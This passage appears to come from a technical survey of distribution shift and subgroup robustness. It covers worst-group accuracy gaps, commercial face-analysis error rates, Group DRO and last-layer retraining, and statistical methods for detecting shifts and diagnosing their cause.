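Here "core" means the features that really identify the label, such as the shape of the bird, and a is an attribute such as the background. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird on land, and the bird's shape is 20 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. In the training data, landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds, and a land background is about 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. If shape and background are unrelated within each class, the odds that the bird is a landbird are 3.3 × 19/20, or about 3 to 1.

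The model would be wrong about this bird, but "landbird" is the best guess if the training proportions continue. More data from the same distribution would not change that. If each kind of bird had appeared equally often on land and on water in the training data, the factor of 19 would be 1, and the odds for the same photograph would be 6 to 1 in favour of "waterbird".

Sagawa and colleagues found large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy in networks trained in the usual way. On Waterbirds, test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. They also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up only 0.9% of the training images. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

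The same thing happened with text in MultiNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictory sentences often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so the model used these words as a shortcut for detecting contradiction. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

All these networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in their worst group. They had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning a rule that also worked for new ones.

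### Four kinds of imbalance

Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic ways in which training data can lead to gaps:

| Type | What is unusual about the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute accompanies one label far more often than it will in use | Birds and their backgrounds |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | Comments that mention a minority religion |
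| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | Deaths among hospital patients |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes are missing altogether | Objects against unfamiliar backgrounds |

Under class imbalance, the label frequencies P(y) are uneven, so a model tends to choose the common label when the input is ambiguous. In attribute generalization, some attribute values are missing from the training data, and the model's accuracy on those groups depends on whether it has learned core features that still predict the label there.

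The formula explains attribute imbalance less well. If an attribute is equally rare among all the labels, it cancels out, and there is no reason for a model with unlimited data to do worse when the attribute appears. In practice, the model has few examples of how each label looks in that group. Collecting more of these examples should help, whereas collecting more data with the same spurious correlation would not.

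Real datasets often combine several types. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has both attribute and class imbalance, and its smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images. A group can also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to its size, such as blurred images or unreliable labels.

### Commercial face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". These are the error rates from April and May 2017:

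| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper describes these figures as one minus the positive predictive value. Its other figures imply that they are simply the percentage of each group that the service misclassified.)

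Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the sample but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Error rates by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++, for example, had an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women, but only 21.3% for all women and 16.5% for all darker-skinned people.

The photographs could have caused part of the difference, because those from European parliaments tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African photographs separately, since these were consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The three services' error rates for darker women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, close to those in the full sample. No service made a mistake on the lighter women, but there were only about 27 of them, so the true error rate for this group could still be several per cent.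 The South African results are good evidence that image quality does not explain most of the gap.

The cause of the accuracy gap is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public collections of faces and found that 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. A similar imbalance in the companies' training data is a likely cause, but the companies had not described that data. Buolamwini and Gebru also point out that skin type may be associated with face shape or with ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data.

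Researchers repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error rate between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing average accuracy. Microsoft and IBM stressed the importance of training data in their announcements but did not give enough detail to show how much new data contributed.

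The second test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not covered. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter men. This suggests that publicity encouraged the other three companies to improve, but nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have done in 2017.

The improvement may also have been partly specific to this test. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but the original paper contained enough information to reconstruct the collection. IBM also reported an error of only 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the independent one, because it counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence.

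A smaller gap on one task does not guarantee a smaller gap on another. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program.

### Gaps in comments, reviews and satellite images

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets to study shifts that arise in practice. One, CivilComments, contains 448,000 online comments, and the task is to identify the toxic ones. A model trained in the usual way classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the group where it did worst. The groups are defined by whether a comment is toxic and which of eight identities it mentions, such as Muslim, Black or female. The model may have learned to treat mentions of some identities as a sign of toxicity.

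Only part of the 36-point difference comes from the identities. Most comments are harmless, so a model can have high average accuracy while missing many toxic comments of every kind. The worst of 16 overlapping groups will also look somewhat worse than it is, because chance affects which group comes last.

In another dataset, of Amazon reviews, the model predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for a reviewer at the 10th percentile it was 53.8%. Chance would produce some of this spread even if the model were equally good for everyone. With 75 reviews per person, for example, it would put the 10th percentile at about 65%.

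Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close using the text alone. One reviewer wrote that the colour of a pair of shoes faded very quickly and still gave them five stars. If another reviewer would have written the same words and given three stars, the model cannot predict both ratings correctly without knowing who wrote each review.

The FMoW satellite images combine a gap between regions with a shift over time. The model learns to recognise 62 types of building or land use from images taken before 2013. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%. Koh and colleagues checked whether the later images were simply harder by replacing some of the training data with images from the later period. Accuracy on the same test rose to 48.6%, so shift caused a substantial part of the failure. Accuracy was about 33% in Africa, compared with 55% in the Americas, which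 have far more images.

These results don't show how common large gaps are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They examined several other real shifts that caused no appreciable drop and left them out.

### Changing the weight of each group

The simplest fix is to give small groups more weight in training. If the four groups in Waterbirds get equal total weight, each image of a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each image of a landbird on land. Relying on the background then no longer reduces the weighted average error, but the model depends heavily on the 56 images of waterbirds on land. The effective sample size falls from 4,795 to about 650.

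Equal weights also don't guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead minimizes the largest group loss:

minimize over models: max R_g, where the maximum runs over the groups

Suppose a developer can choose between three models, with these error rates:

| Model | Large group (95%) | Small group (5%) | Average | Average with equal weights | Largest |
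|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 21% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 10% |
| C | 8% | 9% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 9% |

Ordinary training selects A, equal weights select B, and Group DRO selects C. Whether C is better than B is a matter of judgement, because C's error is one point lower in the small group but three points higher in the large one.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and adjusts it during training. In a simplified version, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size and the loss is that group's loss, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups each have a weight of 0.5 and their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60. The model then takes a training step using the new weights, and the process repeats. A group stops gaining weight once its loss is no longer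 above the others.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this often did little for large neural networks with standard settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. When a network fits every training example perfectly, its average loss and its largest group loss are both already close to zero. Reweighting has the same problem, because a loss that close to zero stays close to zero even when multiplied by 62.

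The network therefore must not fit the training data perfectly. Penalizing large parameters more heavily is one way to prevent this. The researchers increased the usual penalty by a factor of 1,000 for CelebA and 10,000 for Waterbirds. Group DRO then achieved worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds.

With ordinary training, the heavier penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 37.8% and 21.3%. When a network can't fit every training example, ordinary training gives up accuracy on the small groups. On MultiNLI, a heavier penalty did not help, but stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy with Group DRO to 77.7%.

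A model may still do worse on new examples from small groups. With the heavy penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a tuned constant. This gives small groups more weight in training. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

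They then tuned all three approaches over the same range of penalties and stopping times:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, reweighted | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

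Most of the improvement on the two image datasets came from reweighting, a simpler method. On MultiNLI, reweighting slightly reduced performance on the worst group, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of others.

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. It also needs a group label for every training example, and someone has to know in advance which groups matter. Some methods try to estimate the worst subpopulation without such labels. In WILDS, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%.

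### Retraining only the last layer

In a neural network classifier, most of the layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer scores each label by adding up these features with different weights. A network that relies on the background may therefore have learned good features for the bird but given them too little weight in the last layer.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested bird classifiers on images with the backgrounds removed. A network trained on data like Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. Its accuracy rose to 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. Even a network whose training data always paired each type of bird with its usual background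 reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary images.

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features and fits a new last layer to a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common. For example, a network might have one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the bird has a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land gets a score of 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background does not help predict the label, so its new weight should be close to zero. With weights of 1 and 0, the score is +1, and the network correctly classifies the bird as a waterbird.

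This takes only minutes on one graphics processor. The balanced examples should not come from the original training data, because the network may have memorised it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that new examples worked significantly better.

The method depends on features that the network has learned. The networks in the bird experiment had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and probably had useful features for birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder object at the bottom. The label depended on the harder object, but in training the digit always matched the label.

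These networks relied entirely on the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. When the object was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still reach high accuracy using their features. When the object was a car or a truck, the features contained too little information for this unless the training data included some exceptions, though 1% was enough for good results.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group but that the retrained model was still susceptible to spurious correlations. A feature may mix information about the disease with information about something else, and changing the feature's weight cannot separate the two.

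### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, picked the best using validation data, and repeated the training three times. In the hardest version of the test, no group labels were available for training or choosing settings, so methods designed to balance groups balanced classes instead.

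Ordinary training averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy across the datasets. Group DRO averaged 64.5%, and DFR was highest at 66.2%. But several algorithms designed for this problem did no better than ordinary training, and one averaged only 52.9%.

DFR's gains came from four datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, from 57.6% to 73.7% on CelebA, and from 50.1% to 60.8% on a multi-site collection of chest X-rays. On the other eight datasets, DFR was on average slightly worse than ordinary training.

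To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training data either while the network learned its features or while it learned its last layer. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points:

| Main type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
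| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped when the network had suitable features but weighted them badly. It didn't help with attribute imbalance, which required better features, and neither balancing nor better features helped with attributes missing from training. A developer who doesn't know which type of shift is responsible therefore has little basis for choosing a fix. Pretraining on larger and more varied image datasets, however, consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

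Group labels are useful for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, even when the training algorithm does not use them. Choosing the model with the best average accuracy can undo the benefits of a repair. On six of the datasets, this rule gave a worst-group accuracy averaging 15.0 points below the best available, and on CheXpert the gap was 30.9 points.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst label is a surprisingly good substitute. This method requires no information about groups, and on average it came within 1.8 points of the best choice. It probably works because many of the worst groups in these datasets belong to a label on which the model does badly. It would be less reliable if the model made more errors on a group across every label, since its average accuracy on each label could still be high.

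Training algorithms designed to balance groups did much better when they were given group labels. On Waterbirds, Group DRO achieved 91.4% with group labels in a study by Sagawa and colleagues, and 73.1% without them in a study by Yang and colleagues. Other differences between the two studies may explain part of the gap.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also worsen other metrics. In several datasets, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative relation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (the lowest positive predictive value).

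Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model detects 30 of them and raises 19 false alarms, so its precision is 61%. A second model, trained on balanced data, detects 45 but raises 95 false alarms. Its precision is only 32%, so about two out of three of its alarms are false. If the ill are the worst group, the second model still looks like a great success, because accuracy among them rises from 60% to 90%.

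The second model may still be better if a missed case is far more serious than an unnecessary examination. Worst-group accuracy is not enough to decide which model is better, because it does not measure how many false alarms a model raises for each correct one.

### From one hospital to another

A developer may close the gap between two groups' error rates at one hospital, only for it to reopen at another. A group's error rate is an average over different kinds of cases, and the proportions of those cases can change. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% on images from new scanners and 28% on images from old ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. At the first hospital, one in ten images comes from an old scanner in both groups, so each group has an error rate of 10%. At the second hospital, this is still true of one group, but six in ten of the other group's images come from old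 scanners. That group's error rate is therefore 20%, although the model has not changed and does not use group membership.

Shortcuts can make this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another, the token helps predict the disease. At a third hospital, the token may be absent or look different, so the network loses a clue it relied on.

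In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, one group made up 88.5% of the multi-site X-ray training images and another only 0.2%. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 50.1%, and even the best method reached only 61.8%. The experiment tested combinations of attribute and label that were already in the training data, so it does not show how the models would perform at a new hospital.

Koh and colleagues tested a model that detects breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% on images from a different hospital. Earlier research suggests that the main cause is differences in how laboratories stain the tissue. Group DRO, with each training hospital as a group, did not improve accuracy at the new hospital. Its accuracy there was 68.4%, but the small difference from 70.3% means little because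 results varied by 6 or 7 points between runs. The study measured overall accuracy rather than differences between groups of patients.

Two other WILDS datasets come closer to the question because they test the worst group in a new setting. On satellite images from later years, accuracy in the worst region was 30.8% with Group DRO and 32.3% with ordinary training. The other dataset involves estimating wealth from satellite images of countries that were not in the training data. Performance is measured separately for urban and rural areas, and the worse result is used. The correlation between estimated and actual wealth was 0.39 with Group DRO and 0.45 with ordinary training.

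These results give little reason to expect that protecting the worst group in training will protect it elsewhere. The evidence is indirect, though, because no experiment closed a gap at one site and then measured it at another. The satellite datasets also define their groups partly by year or country, so Group DRO was not aimed only at the gap the tests measured.

A hospital that adopts a model would therefore have to measure the error in each group again using its own patients. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 3 points, it needs roughly 400 labelled cases from the group. If the group makes up 5% of its patients, a random sample would have to include about 8,000 people, so deliberately selecting patients from that group would take much less work.

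## How can one tell that a shift has occurred and that it caused a failure?

Labelling several hundred cases from every group takes time, but a hospital has the inputs as soon as it starts to use a model, so developers often look for shift in the inputs while they wait for labels. This can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the model still works.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

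A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as a patient's age. It compares the shares of earlier and later examples that fall below each value and takes the largest difference. Suppose 60% of the earlier patients and 75% of the later ones are under 70, and this is the largest difference. With 100 patients in each sample, this difference of 0.15 is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.19. With 1,000 in each, about 0.06 is enough.

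An image contains thousands of numbers, so developers usually reduce it to a few before testing for shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to do this, and the best overall used the classifier's outputs. A digit classifier gives ten probabilities for each image, and the researchers tested each one separately. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so they required a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

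Another method is to train a domain classifier, which tells old inputs from new ones. The developer mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and tests it on the rest. If the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, the classifier's long-run accuracy can't exceed 50%. On 200 held-out inputs, half of them old, an accuracy above about 57% would be statistically significant. The classifier also ranks inputs by how typical they are of the new data, so a person can examine the most typical ones to see what changed.

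Rabanser and colleagues altered images of digits and everyday objects by adding noise, rotating them, removing examples of one class and so on. This is the share of these shifts that each method detected:

| New examples | Classifier's probabilities | Domain classifier | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% | 72% |

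Using the classifier's probabilities, the researchers detected 54% of large shifts with 20 new examples, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

A hospital that ran such a test every week at the 5% level would get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Successive inputs also tend to resemble each other, but these tests assume that examples are independent. Rabanser and colleagues left that problem to later work.

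### When a detected shift is harmless

In one experiment, the old images showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the new images showed the same objects from the opposite side. The tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same mixture of writers. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference was highly significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The shift did no apparent harm to the classifier. The p-value may exaggerate the evidence, because it was calculated as if every image were independent. Yadav and Bottou found that half of the test images came from only 48 people, so a few people's way of writing a six could have a large effect on the result.

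A statistically significant result means that a difference probably exists, but the difference may be small. With 20,000 held-out inputs, even 51% accuracy from a domain classifier would be significant. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts and needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. But these inputs may not be typical of the new data, so the model's accuracy on them could be a poor estimate of its accuracy on the new data as a whole.

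### Estimating how common each label has become

If only the label frequencies have changed, a developer can work out the new ones from the model's predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, but one week in January the model flags 5%. The true share could be higher or lower than 5%, because the model misses some cases and raises some false alarms. The developer can correct for both errors with the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each label for cases of each true label.

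Take the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that a specialist clinic used on patients half of whom were ill. Suppose that it flags 18% of people in a new population. If π is the share of people who are ill, then

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18

so π = 0.08/0.8 = 10%. The developer has found the new prevalence without diagnosing anyone, and can use it to reweight the clinic's data as before. With more labels there are more equations, one for each predicted label:

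share predicted as i = Σ (probability of predicting i when the truth is j) · (new frequency of j)

where the sum runs over the true labels j. The equations have a unique solution if the confusion matrix is invertible, which in the two-label case means that the model flags ill and healthy people at different rates. The model need not be accurate, but a poor one gives imprecise results. An error of 2 percentage points in the flagged share becomes an error of 2.5 points in π for the test above. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, it would become 20 points.

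*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative, based on maximum likelihood, that treats the model's predicted probabilities as the true ones. A common way to compute the estimate is to start with a guess at the new frequencies, adjust each patient's probability to fit that guess, average the results to get a better guess, and repeat. This method uses more of the information in the predictions, but its estimates can be wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate.

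Both methods assume that every label in the new data appeared in training and that each label's typical inputs have stayed the same. Suppose only 2% of the new population is ill, but a new scanner has raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 16.5%. The test again flags about 18% of people, and the calculation again gives a prevalence of 10%, five times the true figure.

Sometimes the predictions reveal such an error. Under pure label shift, this test must flag between 10% and 90% of any large population. If it flagged 4%, something besides the label proportions would have changed.

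### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

Imagine two towns in which half of the summer afternoons are hot and half are mild. A model predicts high demand for grid electricity on hot afternoons and low demand on mild ones. In the first town, both predictions are right 90% of the time. In the second, rooftop solar panels have changed the pattern, and both are right only 10% of the time.

The temperatures in the two towns have the same distribution, and so do the model's predictions. Any alarm that depends only on these is therefore equally likely to go off in either town, even with a larger sample or a more sophisticated detector. Detecting the difference requires readings of actual demand.

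Concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, which a detector may pick up. But Tamang and colleagues point out that the relation between input and label can change whether or not the inputs do. An alarm based on inputs can therefore stay silent during a serious failure, or go off when nothing is wrong.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods nevertheless estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. They work only under assumptions about how the new data differ from the old.

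Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of held-out examples from the old data. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of the new examples fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 75%.

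The calculation assumes that the share of examples below this threshold continues to match the share of errors. In the two-town example, the model is equally confident in both towns, so the method would predict 90% accuracy in both. The method would also fail if the model became confidently wrong, as a bird classifier might on a landbird in front of water. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that no method can work without some assumption about the shift.

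A developer can also estimate a model's error rate by training two copies from different random starting points and measuring how often they disagree. The disagreement rate can be close to the copies' error rate, but only if they make fairly independent mistakes, in the sense that their combined probabilities are well calibrated. If both copies have learned to rely on the background, they may agree on nearly every image and be wrong about many.

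A more elaborate version, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), compares many models. On some shifts, the models' accuracies on old and new data fall along a straight line after rescaling, and agreement between pairs of models falls along nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so the developer can use it to find the line and then predict a model's accuracy on new data. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose pairs with 90% agreement on old data have 80% on new data, and pairs with 80% on old data have 60% on new. A model with 85% accuracy on old data should then have about 70% on new data. This prediction has no basis if the accuracies do not fall along a line.

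### Splitting a fall in accuracy into its parts

Once some labels arrive, the developer can measure the error rate directly and ask why it rose. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the increase into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels.

The relation can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore define a shared distribution of inputs,

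s(x) proportional to p(x) · q(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the old and new distributions. It gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. Let r_old(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old relation, and r_new(x) its expected loss under the new one. The increase in loss is then the sum of three differences:

1. The average of r_old over shared inputs, minus its average over old inputs.
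2. The average of r_new over shared inputs, minus the average of r_old over the same inputs.
3. The average of r_new over new inputs, minus its average over shared inputs.

The middle difference measures the changed relation, because it keeps the inputs fixed. The other two measure changes in the inputs.

Suppose that 80% of the old data come from people under 50, compared with 20% of the new data. The model's error rates for younger and older people are 10% and 20% under the old relation, and 15% and 30% under the new one. The overall error rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution is half younger and half older people, so the error there is 15% under the old relation and 22.5% under the new. The changed relation accounts for 7.5 points of the 15-point increase. The changed inputs account for the other 7.5 points, 3 between the old data and the shared distribution and 4.5 between the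 shared distribution and the new data.

For real data, the developer can estimate the shared distribution with a domain classifier. The developer weights each old example by the probability that an input like it came from the new data, and each new example by the probability that an input like it came from the old data. Both probabilities assume equal amounts of old and new data.

Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They knew what had changed because they had constructed the shifts themselves. These are the parts of the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

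| Training data | New data | More of the hard but familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 | All ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 | All ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The standard errors were between about 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the method clearly identified the main type of shift in each case. The first model's data left out education, and Marylanders tend to have more of it than West Virginians. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining the model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The missing variable had made a difference in population look like a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For the model trained only on people up to 25, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

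The split between the two input terms is less informative. In the third case, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though most of the loss fell under rare or unseen inputs, which might suggest that the developer needed new data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split can be somewhat arbitrary.

The diagnosis also depends on how the model represents the inputs. On the FMoW satellite images, a network trained in the ordinary way lost 7.4 points of accuracy between the old and new images, all of it due to changes in the network's features rather than in their relation to the label. Cai and colleagues compared this with a method called DANN, which trains the network to make old and new images hard to tell apart by their features. DANN reduced the loss due to changed features to 1.7 points, but a changed relation between features and label now accounted for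 5.3, and the network was no more accurate on the new images.

The method needs labels from the new distribution and enough overlap between old and new inputs. It applies to average losses but not directly to measures such as worst-group accuracy. It also doesn't identify what caused a relation to change. In the dispute over Google Flu Trends, for example, it could not have separated the effects of media alarm from those of changes to the search engine.

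A new task may also just be harder. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) illustrates this with simulated data for which the researchers knew the best possible predictor for each new distribution. Performance changed with the distribution even when they used the best predictor for each one. A developer who compares a model's new score only with its old one would blame the model for this change as well. It helps to train another model on the new data, as Koh and colleagues did with the satellite images, and compare the two models on the same test.

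### Census, traffic and taxi data

In a study called WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition to find out which kind of shift is most common in tabular data. They began with a measure that allows for difficulty:

relative regret = (error of the old model on new data)/(lowest error achievable on new data) − 1

Relative regret is the percentage by which the old model's error rate exceeds that of the best model of the same type trained on the new data. If the old model is wrong 22% of the time and the best new one 20%, the relative regret is 10%. Relative regret was small in five widely used comparisons between demographic groups, which suggests that the relation between label and input was much the same across the groups. Such benchmarks are therefore a poor test of methods meant to handle concept shift, which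 is a change in that relation.

Liu and colleagues then looked at differences between places and years. The table shows some of their examples. The last column shows how well a straight line relates many models' accuracy on old data to their accuracy on new data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
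| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the paper's main analysis, a changed relation between inputs and labels caused most of the fall in accuracy in 87.2% of the 169 pairs of old and new data where accuracy fell by more than 8 points (the introduction gives 80%). The straight line relating models' accuracy on old data to their accuracy on new data tended to fit badly when the relation between inputs and labels had changed, so a method that predicts accuracy from agreement between models is least reliable when developers most need a warning.

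*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study, and its 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 distribution pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes were still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its settings affected performance more than the details of how a method defined robustness.

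These proportions may not apply to other data. Most of the shifts are between places with different economies, and the 87.2% covers only pairs with a large fall in performance. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of the changes in the relation between input and label. They expect fewer such changes in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label.

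They also looked for the groups in which the relation had changed most. They trained one model on each place, concentrating on the shared inputs, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed. Between California and Puerto Rico, the largest differences were among college-educated people in business, management and education. A developer with a limited budget could collect new labels from that group first.

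### The worst subpopulation of a given size

To gauge before deployment how much a change in population could worsen a model's performance, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. Their method requires only a choice of attributes Z, such as age and race, whereas Group DRO requires a list of groups.

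Let μ(z) be the model's expected loss for people with attributes z. The worst subpopulation of size α consists of the people with the highest μ(z), so its loss is

W(α) = average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of people

Suppose the error rate is 2% for 60% of patients, 5% for another 30%, 20% for another 6% and 40% for the last 4%. The average error rate is 5.5%. The last two groups make up the worst tenth of patients, and their combined error rate is (6 × 20% + 4 × 40%)/10 = 28%. The worst fifth has an error rate of 16.5%. If 16.5% is the highest acceptable rate, the model is acceptable for every subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of patients, but not for some smaller ones.

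Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the loss from Z, and use the rest to find the worst share and estimate its loss. They use predicted losses because picking out the cases with the highest observed losses wouldn't identify any recognisable kind of patient. If a model is wrong 5.5% of the time, for example, the worst 5% of cases are all errors. Li and colleagues also correct for errors in the second model's predictions, which would otherwise carry over into the estimate.

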